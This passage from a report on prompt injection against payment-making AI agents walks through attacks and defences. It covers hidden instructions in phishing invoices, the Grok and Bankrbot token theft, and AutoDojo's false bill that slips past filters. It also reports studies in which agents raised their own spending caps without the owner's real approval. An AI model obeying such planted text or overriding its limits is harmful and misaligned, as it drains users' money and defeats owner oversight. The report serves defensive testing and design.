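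Khodayari and colleagues list several aims of injected instructions, including disrupting AI systems, improving someone's reputation, protecting content and detecting bots. They also ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and models followed them less often when the format preserved the page's structure. This may be because the structure shows when an instruction comes from a comment or a page header, which makes it easier to reject.

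The figure of one in 100,000 doesn't measure a user's risk per page, because agents reach pages through search results and links, not at random. The licence scammer, for example, worked to appear at the top of the results for a particular problem. A single prominent page could reach more agents than thousands of rarely visited ones.

### Invoices aimed at email agents

Email lets a criminal choose which company and employee to target, and when, rather than wait for an agent to visit a website.

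Invoice fraud was happening on a large scale before anyone aimed it at agents. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which a criminal posed as the chief executives of the target companies. The emails asked accounts departments to make a bank payment of nearly $50,000, and included a made-up invoice and an earlier exchange with the supposed supplier. The templates showed signs of generative AI, but the emails were written to persuade people rather than AI agents.

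In October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security found a similar fraud with an extra instruction for AI agents. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its October 26 report on the campaign. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails in detail.

The emails mostly went to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. They carried invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company, included a fake reply history, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

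A person would see only the message and its PDF invoice, but an email agent could also read a hidden instruction to forward them, with the invoice unchanged, to an address that looked like the company's accounts-payable department. The instruction did not involve making a payment, but if the agent obeyed, the people or software that handle payments would receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox instead of a stranger's.

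A spending limit on the agent would not help here, because forwarding an email costs nothing. The defender would have to restrict what the agent can forward, or have the accounts department check each invoice with the supplier through a known contact.

Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged the attack and recommended reporting it. In his account of the tests, Trent mentions no model that forwarded the invoice and no company that lost money, so the campaign still counts as "text found". But the criminal intent is much clearer than it is for an odd comment on a website, because this text went to real employees in a live fraud.

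Sublime uses "direct" for an email that tries to make an agent act, and "indirect" for one that tries to make a security filter accept a malicious message. By the more common definition, both are indirect prompt injection.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on October 7 that the security company Barracuda, like Sublime, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Adding a line of instructions for AI agents to a phishing email takes a criminal almost no extra effort, so the method could spread even if it rarely works.

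### The $175,000 transfer through Grok and Bankrbot

Confirmed losses are much rarer than planted text. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, published by the security company Darktrace on May 1, 2026, reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Three days later, news reports said an attacker had obtained about $175,000 in cryptocurrency with an encoded message to two AI systems.

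One of the systems was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers public posts on X. The other was Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in posts. Bankr, the company behind it, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, and had created one for Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, so Bankrbot could treat a post by Grok as an order from the wallet's owner.

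The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked Bankrbot's full transfer functions, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker then posted the encoded message. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok decoded it and replied publicly with a plain-English instruction that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot then sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address.

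BeInCrypto quotes Bankr as saying that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". Bankrbot also announced the transfer on X, and the transaction is on a public blockchain. This case therefore meets the "money lost" grade.

The details of the message are less certain because the attacker's post is gone and CryptoSlate reconstructed its content from other posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* accordingly uses "reportedly" for most of the steps.

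Estimates of the value also vary. BeInCrypto reports that the tokens were worth nearly $174,000 when Bankrbot sent them, but its headline gives $150,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives two slightly different ranges. In this case, the monitor's description of a real financial loss is correct.

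The payment system did not reverse the transfer, but Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said the attacker had returned 80% of the funds. That would leave about $35,000 missing at BeInCrypto's valuation. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's account of the recovery. It called the incident theft and said the attacker had offered the money only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details.

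According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to stop one model from passing an injected instruction to the other. The developers left that block out when they rewrote the agent, and added a stricter one after the theft. The original block would have worked even if Grok had failed to recognise the trick, because it did not depend on either model's judgement.

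This case differs from the danger to an ordinary shopper because the attacker wrote to Grok directly instead of waiting for it to find a poisoned page. There was also no user who had asked for a purchase and might have noticed a problem. According to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The theft shows that an agent's output can trigger a real payment when another program accepts it as authorisation, but it does not show that anyone has lost money to hidden text on a website.

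The Bankrbot case was also unusually easy to discover, because Grok's reply and Bankrbot's announcement were public posts and anyone could follow the tokens on the blockchain. A $3 card charge for a fake licence would leave no public trace, and the user might never question it. The small number of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that few people have lost money.

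## Testing an agent's resistance and the defences around the model

Few thefts are on record, so a company whose AI agent makes payments can't judge the agent's safety from other people's losses. It has to plant attacks in what the agent reads and check where the money goes. The results depend heavily on who writes the attacks. In one set of banking tests, a filter stopped every attack until an automated attacker rewrote the text a few times, after which more than half succeeded.

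### How to run a test

The tester starts with a copy of the agent that has the same model, instructions, tools and memory as the one in use, but controls only test money. A payment processor's test mode, a cryptocurrency test network or a simulated bank can provide the money. If the real agent has spending limits or asks for confirmation, the copy should too. Repeating the tests without these safeguards will show how much of the protection comes from the model.

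The tasks should resemble real user requests. An agent that pays household bills should get some requests that name the payee and amount, and others that require it to find them in an invoice or email. The tester then puts attacks in each place where a stranger could write text the agent will read.

Software should score each run using the balances in the test accounts and the record of tool calls, not the agent's own report. The tool calls also show how far a failed attack got, for example whether the agent had chosen the attacker as payee.

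An attack success rate means little by itself, since an agent that never pays anyone scores 0%. The tester also needs to count the legitimate tasks the agent completes, both with and without attacks.

Testers should count false alarms, in which a defence blocks a genuine document or payment, separately. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, one of which is malicious, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the genuine ones. Staff have to release about 100 genuine invoices for every attack the filter catches, and they may soon start releasing blocked invoices without checking them.

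### AgentDojo's banking tasks

A common starting point is AgentDojo, a test environment that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. The agent runs in a real loop of tool calls, and each call changes the state of a simulated account. The banking part has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as getting money sent to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases.

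*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tasks by how much the user leaves open. In four of the 16, the request gives the action and all the details. In 11, it gives the action, but the agent has to find a detail such as the payee or the amount in what it reads. In the remaining task, the agent does whatever a document tells it. AgentDojo therefore covers requests like "pay this invoice" fairly well, but has only one task like "do what this letter asks".

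AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed note inside a document. The note is addressed to the AI assistant and written as if the user were asking it to do another task first. GPT-4o-mini, with no defence, did what the attacker wanted in 63.9% of the banking cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in none.

A tester needs a run without the defence for comparison, because a filter that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Weak agents can also look safe. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office-work tasks because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of their trial cases.

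A fixed note is also a weak test because a developer can build a defence that recognises its wording. Such a defence will score well without being any better at stopping fraud.

### AutoDojo's rewritten attacks

AutoDojo keeps AgentDojo's tasks and accounts but replaces the fixed note with an attacker that learns from its results. It first tries several existing attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then reads the five best attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, guesses what kind of defence might be present, and writes a new version. AutoDojo plants this version, runs the agent and adds the score to the ranking. After six rounds, it returns the most successful new text.

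The attacker can't see the model, its reasoning or the defence, and learns only how many attempts succeeded. This is realistic for payment fraud, because a criminal can count the payments that arrive but not the agents that ignored the injected text. The same text also has to work for different user requests, because the criminal doesn't know what the user will ask.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table shows the banking results for GPT-4o-mini, the model easiest to fool on these tasks.

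| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo's attacks | Tasks completed with no attack present (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 67.4% | 9 |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in retrieved text | 50.7% | 54.2% | 9 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 56.3% | 9 |
| DataFilter (filter) | 22.2% | 40.3% | 9 |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 5.6% | 22.2% | 8 |
| Progent (limits on tool calls) | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8 |
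| DRIFT (limits on tool calls) | 4.9% | 10.4% | 8 |
| ROPE (checks where payment details came from) | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 0% | 0% | 7 |

The result for PIGuard, a small model trained to detect prompt injection, changes the most. In these tests, PIGuard scored each sentence of the retrieved text, and the software removed any flagged sentences before the agent read the rest.

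In one case that Ma and colleagues trace, the user asks the agent to pay the December bill. In the fixed attack, the file contains the note to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it, leaving the agent with nothing to act on. AutoDojo's version looks like an ordinary bill, with a "verification fee" of 0.01, a payee account and a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard lets the whole file through, and the agent pays the attacker and reports that it has settled the bill.

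PIGuard checks for sentences that read like instructions to an AI, and this bill has none. The user has already told the agent to pay, so the attacker only needs to supply the account number. A filter can't detect that the number is wrong without something to compare it with, such as the supplier's saved details.

The tiny amount is also misleading. Here the attacker wanted to use the payment to leak information, by having the agent put a private detail from the user's transaction history in the payment reference. The same false bill could presumably ask for a more ordinary sum.

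AutoDojo can get past PIGuard with little effort. Across banking, travel and workplace-messaging tasks, its attacks succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two rounds of rewriting, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Showing the attacker PIGuard's internal scores lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the attacker then wrote text mild enough to pass the filter but less effective at manipulating the agent.

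Newer models resist these attacks much better, though they are not immune. AutoDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, with no defence, in three of the 144 banking cases. It succeeded in 13.2% of them against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, protected by PIGuard, where the fixed attack never succeeded.

Ma and colleagues ran each setting once, and a single completed banking task changes the score by six percentage points, so small differences mean little. Four of the six researchers helped develop ROPE, so its perfect banking score needs independent confirmation. AutoDojo reports results only for newly written attacks, whereas a criminal could use whichever text worked best, old or new.

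Precise user requests also appear to make attacks less likely to succeed. Across the three kinds of task, AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request was complete, 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail, and 54.2% when the agent had to find out what to do from a document. The last figure comes from only four tasks.

### What filters and reminders cost

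A filter is easy to add because it works on the text before the model receives it, without changing the model. Its main drawback is that it removes some useful text by mistake. PIGuard did not reduce the number of banking tasks that any of the five models completed, but it cut the number of travel tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed from 16 out of 20 to one. A company that tested the filter only on bill payments would miss this problem with travel bookings.

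DataFilter is a larger language model that reads the user's request alongside the retrieved text and removes injected instructions from that text. It removed much less of what the agent needed, but let through more of AutoDojo's attacks than ProtectAI did.

The simplest defence in the tests was a reminder, a sentence placed before each piece of retrieved text that tells the model not to follow instructions in it. It barely helped GPT-4o-mini, but with the newer GPT-5.4-mini it cut AutoDojo's success on the banking tasks from 10.4% to 1.4% without lowering the number of tasks the agent completed. The defence depends on the model following the reminder.

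These defences do worse when the attacker knows more about them. Ma and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which the attackers knew exactly which defence they faced and had ample computing power and human help. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences based on filters or added prompts. Few criminals will go to that trouble for a $3 fee, but they might do so to target an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

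### Models trained to resist

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. They put attacks into simulated tasks and reward the model for carrying on with the user's request. This protection adds no separate step when the agent runs, and it benefits every company that uses the model. However, these companies can't inspect or repair it, and they have to test again whenever the developer changes the model.

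OpenAI has automated its test attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results OpenAI published in August 2026. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which matter more for payments, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

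By October, OpenAI had newer figures. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.87% of the indirect attacks worked. If OpenAI used the same tests as in August, this is an improvement of roughly a quarter on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the more powerful model in the family, describes it as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

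In Anthropic's tests, the success of prompt injection attacks depended on the setting. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards around it. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against the next version, Opus 4.6, succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when the model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its graphical interface.

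An agent that shops through a store's ordinary pages works much more like the second of these than the first, so a perfect score for coding is little evidence that the agent is safe at a checkout.

Opus 5 did far better in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

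Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that resistance also improved in a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but also finds the model more likely to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in themselves, as a bookkeeper might do with a supplier's invoice. The model probably follows instructions in such text more readily because it arrives as part of the user's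 own message.

One of the newest results for Google's models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The attacks aim at outcomes such as data theft and ransomware, so they don't measure how often the model would make a fraudulent payment.

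These percentages cannot be used to rank the developers, because each company chose its own tasks, attackers and number of attempts, and only some figures include extra safeguards. They are more useful for comparing one company's models on the same test, or for deciding which model to test first.

### MELON's comparison of two runs

A defender can also ignore the wording of the text and look at what the agent does with it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that once an injection has taken over an agent, its next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. If U is the user's request, H the agent's earlier actions and D the retrieved data, then after a successful attack:

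P(next action | U, H, D) ≈ P(next action | D)

If there is no injection, removing the user's request should change what the agent does. MELON checks this by running the model twice at each step, once as usual and once in a masked run. The masked run replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally needs no tools, drops the earlier actions and supplies all the retrieved text in one block.

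Suppose the user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email tells the agent to send €500 to a stranger. The masked run leaves out the user's request but keeps the email, so the model may produce the €500 transfer there as well. If both runs produce the transfer, MELON stops the agent.

The two runs may not reach the transfer at the same time, because the original run might finish the summary first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It converts the calls into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and measures the cosine of the angle between them. A value above a fixed threshold counts as a match.

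Many injections that work in the masked run fail in the original one, where the model still has the user's request to follow. Raising the alarm whenever the masked run called a tool would be simpler, but it would stop the agent in those cases too and interrupt legitimate work for no benefit.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four kinds of attack. Combined with a protective prompt, MELON reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32%, and the agent still completed 68.72% of its tasks. MELON runs the model a second time at every step, which roughly doubles the computation required.

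The false bill from AutoDojo would probably get past MELON. The bill contains no command, so the agent would pay it only in the original run, where the user has asked it to. The two runs would therefore differ, just as they would for an honest bill. A request to do whatever a landlord's letter asks could set off a false alarm, because the agent might follow the letter's genuine instructions in both runs. These are predictions from MELON's design, as MELON was not among the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested.

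### Keeping untrusted text away from the payment call

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models instead of trying to recognise attacks. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads the retrieved material and picks out values such as an amount or a date, but it can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

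In the earlier example of the €180 electricity bill, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice amount to the electricity company's saved account. The program opens the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount, looks up the saved account and makes one payment. An instruction in the invoice to pay a €25 processing fee can't add a second payment, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. The invoice could still contain a false amount, so the rules need to cover amounts as well as payees.

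None of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the banking tasks with any of the five models, but CaMeL made the agents much less useful. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 15 of the 16 banking tasks without a defence and only six with CaMeL. CaMeL makes the model write its plan before reading any documents, so the plan can't easily adapt when the task depends on their contents.

CaMeL also needs rules written for each application, so Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks. AgentDyn's developers had found that agents using CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks.

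Other designs accept looser control in return for more flexibility:

- Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which it can update as the agent works. Separate software then enforces the list.
- DRIFT plans the expected sequence of actions and uses a model to check whether each new action fits.
- ROPE lets the agent plan freely but blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as the payee's account, came from untrusted text instead of the user.

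DRIFT depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence by rewording the attack. Across all the AgentDojo tasks in the study, AutoDojo's attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini to 6.4%, from 2.6% for the fixed attack. ROPE and CaMeL track where a value came from, so rewording the attack doesn't help as long as their rules are right.

ROPE also interfered less with the agent's ordinary tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it allowed 13 of the 16 banking tasks, more than twice as many as CaMeL, and still stopped every attack. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of the tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without any defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent.

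A rule based on origin also stops genuine payments. If a new plumber's account number appears only on the plumber's invoice, it comes from untrusted text even if the plumber is honest, and someone has to confirm it another way. This might happen a few times a year for a household with a dozen regular bills, but it would add noticeable work for a company with new suppliers every week.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested eight defences. None combined reliable protection, useful work and quick responses. Controls on the agent's actions required up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent, or refused so early that the agent was no use for complex tasks. Text filters were quick but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

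### From a success rate to a real risk

A success rate of 1% sounds small, but an agent may meet many attacks. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, and the exposures are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the result for a few other values.

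| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | Over 99.9% |

Reading a page or email counts as an exposure here only if it contains an attack. Planted payment instructions seem to be rare on the web, so an agent that occasionally buys a water filter may go years without an exposure. An agent that opens every email sent to an accounts department could have many.

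The published figures for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts are not independent. If they were, a success rate of 17.8% on the first attempt would rise to about 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. VentureBeat reports 78.6% after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The attack probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. In this case, the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts.

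It can also understate the danger, because a criminal who gets no money from one version of a text can write another, so p rises from one exposure to the next. Customers who use the same agent also share its weaknesses. Text that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many others, and the losses will occur together instead of being spread out by chance.

If 300 independent tests all end without a fraudulent payment, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still about 1%. With a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successful attacks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this bound.

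By the same calculation, no successes in 129 browser scenarios puts the bound for Opus 5 at about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one independent test. If each result in Zscaler's 26-model test came from a single run, the bound for a model that did not pay is 95%, so the result is almost uninformative. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent tests without a success. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, a criminal would have a 63% chance of at least one payment from 1,000 exposures.

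The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test whose result did not hold for other attacks. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company to test Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded.

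If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results, so it is safer to count 72 tests, which gives a bound of about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The attack got the agent to run malicious code, not make a payment. Like the false bill, it worked without telling the model to do anything harmful.

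More tests of the original kind would have lowered the calculated bound without making Rehberger's attack any less likely to work. A test is more informative if some of the budget goes to people or software that can study the failures and try again, and if the tester reports how many attempts these attackers had. The result will still go out of date. Ma and colleagues note that a developer could train a filter on AutoDojo's attacks, but AutoDojo could then run the same search against the retrained filter.

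## Payment limits and approvals enforced outside the model

No test can prove that an agent will never pay a criminal, so anyone who gives an agent money also needs controls that still work after an attacker has deceived the model. These controls check each payment the agent requests, regardless of what the agent has read. A limit of $40 per payment stops a $500 transfer whether the cause was a forged invoice, false information in the agent's memory or a mistake.

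A payment limit has to be set where the agent can't change it. If a developer writes "never spend more than $40" in the system prompt, the limit is just more text for the model to weigh. A limit in the software that runs the agent is firmer, unless the agent can edit that software's settings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that hard limits belong as close to the wallet as possible, so they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. For a card, the nearest equivalent is a limit set with the card's issuer.

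| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate wallet with a low balance | Any loss above the balance | The money in the wallet, and later top-ups | Refilling it, and failed purchases when it runs out |
| Caps per payment and per period | Large payments and rapid draining | Small payments that fit under the caps | Asking for an exception for a large purchase |
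| Payee allowlist | Payments to anyone not listed | Unwanted payments to a listed payee | Adding every new payee |
| Delay for new payees | Immediate payments to strangers | Payees the agent has paid before, and warnings nobody reads | Late first payments |
| Simulation before signing | Transactions with a visibly bad result | Changes after the simulation, and losses that look normal | Fees, a short wait and some refused honest transactions |
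| Human approval of the true payee and amount | Payments the person recognises as wrong | Plausible payees and careless approvals | Time and attention |

### Sixteen $3 payments a day

Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 a day without approval, and a prompt injection repeatedly causes it to buy a $3 developer licence like the one Zscaler found. The agent could make 16 payments a day, totalling $48, without exceeding the cap. At that rate, the user would lose $1,440 over 30 days.

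Few agents would buy the same licence sixteen times a day, though an unattended agent that keeps retrying a failed job might come close. A criminal could also collect $3,000 by taking one $3 payment from each of 1,000 users, staying well below each user's cap.

The next table shows how other controls change the 30-day loss if all the payments go to one criminal and the agent buys nothing else.

| Controls | Loss after 30 days |
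|---|---|
| $50 daily cap | $1,440 |
| $50 daily cap and $200 monthly cap | $198 |
| $50 daily cap, and a wallet with $100 and no top-ups | $99 |
| $50 daily cap and a 24-hour hold on new payees, but nobody reads the warning | $1,392 |
| $50 daily cap and a 24-hour hold on new payees, and the owner blocks the payee in time | $0 |

In the last two rows, the payment software blocks payments to a new payee for 24 hours after the agent's first attempt and warns the owner immediately. The delay alone saves only the first day's $48, because after that the payee is no longer new. Nearly all the benefit comes from giving the owner time to object. A stricter version keeps the hold in place until the owner releases it, so the payment stays blocked even if the owner misses the warning.

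A hold also delays legitimate payments. This hardly matters for an electricity bill that is due in two weeks, but it would be a nuisance for someone whose shopping agent often buys from unfamiliar shops. Exempting small payments would remove most of the nuisance, but it would also let the $3 licence through.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a much shorter delay for medium-risk actions. The agent notifies the user, who then has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This could catch a mistake if the user is watching the screen, but not if they are asleep.

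Caps are most useful against a single large loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The stranger had asked for about $320. Reports described this as an error, not an attack, but a $1,000 cap would have stopped the transfer either way. A check on the payee or the amount could also have stopped the Bankrbot transfer, regardless of how the attacker persuaded Grok.

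### What an allowlist lets through

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested payee rules with attacks from a public contest, which offered a $6,500 prize pool to people who could talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of the contestants' attempts on 14 models, with and without a program that checked every transfer against the rules before the transfer went through.

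In the settings that permitted only listed payees, models without the check sent money to an unlisted payee in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. Many runs reused attacks by the same contestant, so Uchibeke uses 790 separate contest sessions to calculate a statistical upper bound on the rate of such payments with the check, which is 0.38% per session.

Uchibeke works for APort, which develops this kind of check. The result covers only one correctly configured payment tool. A program that compares a payee with a list should score zero, so the test mainly confirms that this program worked. It also shows that the models' own refusals did not stop every attack, leaving some for the program to block.

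The check still allowed many payments. In one setting, the rules permitted a single payee and required an audit code. Without the check, the agents asked to make a payment in 79.4% of the runs in that setting. Uchibeke does not judge how many of these payments were legitimate, because the rules allowed documented transfers to that payee. Nor can an allowlist be used to determine whether a payment to an approved payee is legitimate. If the electricity company is on the list, a false reminder could make the agent pay the same bill twice.

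An honest company will usually refund a double payment. The risk is greater when the listed payee is a marketplace or payment processor that passes money on to thousands of sellers. Listing "PayPal", for example, would not stop the $5,000 PayPal request that Unit 42 found. The list needs to identify the final recipient, but some payment systems don't send that information to the software that checks the payment.

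### Caps that agents raised themselves

Payment limits are ineffective if the agent can change them. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, tested this with a wallet that the cryptocurrency company Circle offers for AI agents. The owner can cap the agent's spending, and raising the cap is supposed to require the owner's approval.

The researchers put 10 USDC in the wallet and set a daily cap of 0.01 USDC, or about one cent. They asked the agent to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each, so paying them all in one day would break the cap. The agent could also use the web and the owner's email. Its instructions were to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints, but the task also included a statement that it was working without human supervision.

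The researchers ran the task 20 times with each of ten models, and nine of the ten raised the cap in at least one run. Claude Opus 5.5 never raised it, and instead paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user.

The agents in these runs raised their caps to finish a job that the user had given them, and no attacker took part. The PYMNTS headline *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) suggests that one did, although the article leads with the nine-out-of-ten figure.

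The "at least one run" measure also counts a model that raised the cap once in 20 runs the same as one that did it every time. And a one-cent cap might look like a mistake, so agents might respect a more sensible limit more often. But whether a model raised the cap did not closely follow how capable it was, so a user whose agent has always respected its cap could lose that protection by switching to another model.

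Two further experiments included an attacker. When a planted email encouraged the agent to raise the cap and pay the invoices, the number of models that did so fell to seven. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often than before because they identified the email as a likely injection and left the decision to the user.

In the other experiment, the user asked only for an inbox summary, while an attacker posing as the user sent emails. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker. Qwen and DeepSeek models did this often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did it once. The newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

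Circle's approval step failed because it relied on the user's email account, which the agent could also access. The researchers told Circle about this on September 22, 2026, and Circle now warns users not to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account they use for the wallet. Breckenridge and colleagues call the warning sensible, but point out that it leaves users to restrict the agent's access themselves.

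A sound approval system accepts every payment the owner approves and no others. They also prove that no approval system can be sound if an agent fully controls the device that carries every message between the owner and the payment service. The agent can imitate the owner's side of the exchange, so the service receives exactly the messages it would have received from the owner.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the agent controls the whole device. Most agents have less control, but the remedy is useful for them too. Approval should come through a trusted device that the agent can't control. That device has to show the owner what the approval covers and prove to the service that the approval came from it. A security key without a screen can't show the owner what the approval covers, so the owner has to trust the computer's description of the payment.

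The researchers built a phone app, Countersign, that displays the action and requires a fingerprint or face scan before signing it. They also made a version for hardware wallets, which are separate devices that hold cryptocurrency keys.

The same protection has to cover every setting that limits the agent. Adding a payee, shortening a hold or turning off approvals can do as much damage as raising a cap. Top-ups need it too, because a $100 wallet doesn't limit the loss to $100 if the agent can refill it from the owner's main account. Changes that make the limits stricter can take effect without approval.

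### Simulation and the fake bridge

A cryptocurrency transaction can send money to a payee, exchange one token for another, or permit a program to withdraw tokens later. Simulation runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state, so software or a person can check the result before the wallet signs it.

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, describes a guard that holds the signing key and checks each transaction the agent proposes. The guard simulates the transaction and refuses it if money would go to an ordinary account that is not on the payee list, or if an untrusted program would keep permission to withdraw tokens. It then applies a limit on losses:

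L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

Here V is the value leaving the wallet, excluding payments to listed payees, and L is the part of V for which the wallet gets nothing back. If the agent exchanges $10,000 for tokens worth $9,900, L is $100, below the limit of $325. If it sends $10,000 and gets nothing back, L is $10,000 and the guard refuses to sign. The guard repeats this calculation for a small range of possible token prices and also limits the total loss in a session to $5,000.

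A simulation can go out of date before the transaction runs, for example if someone changes a token's fee or replaces the program that carries out an exchange. Ghosh's guard therefore attaches minimum results to the transaction, such as the least the wallet or the payee must receive. If the real result falls short, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, with these results:

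| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Harmless scenarios completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 100 | 100 |
| Simulation with the same policy checks, but no minimum results | 81 | 117 |
| Full Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 |

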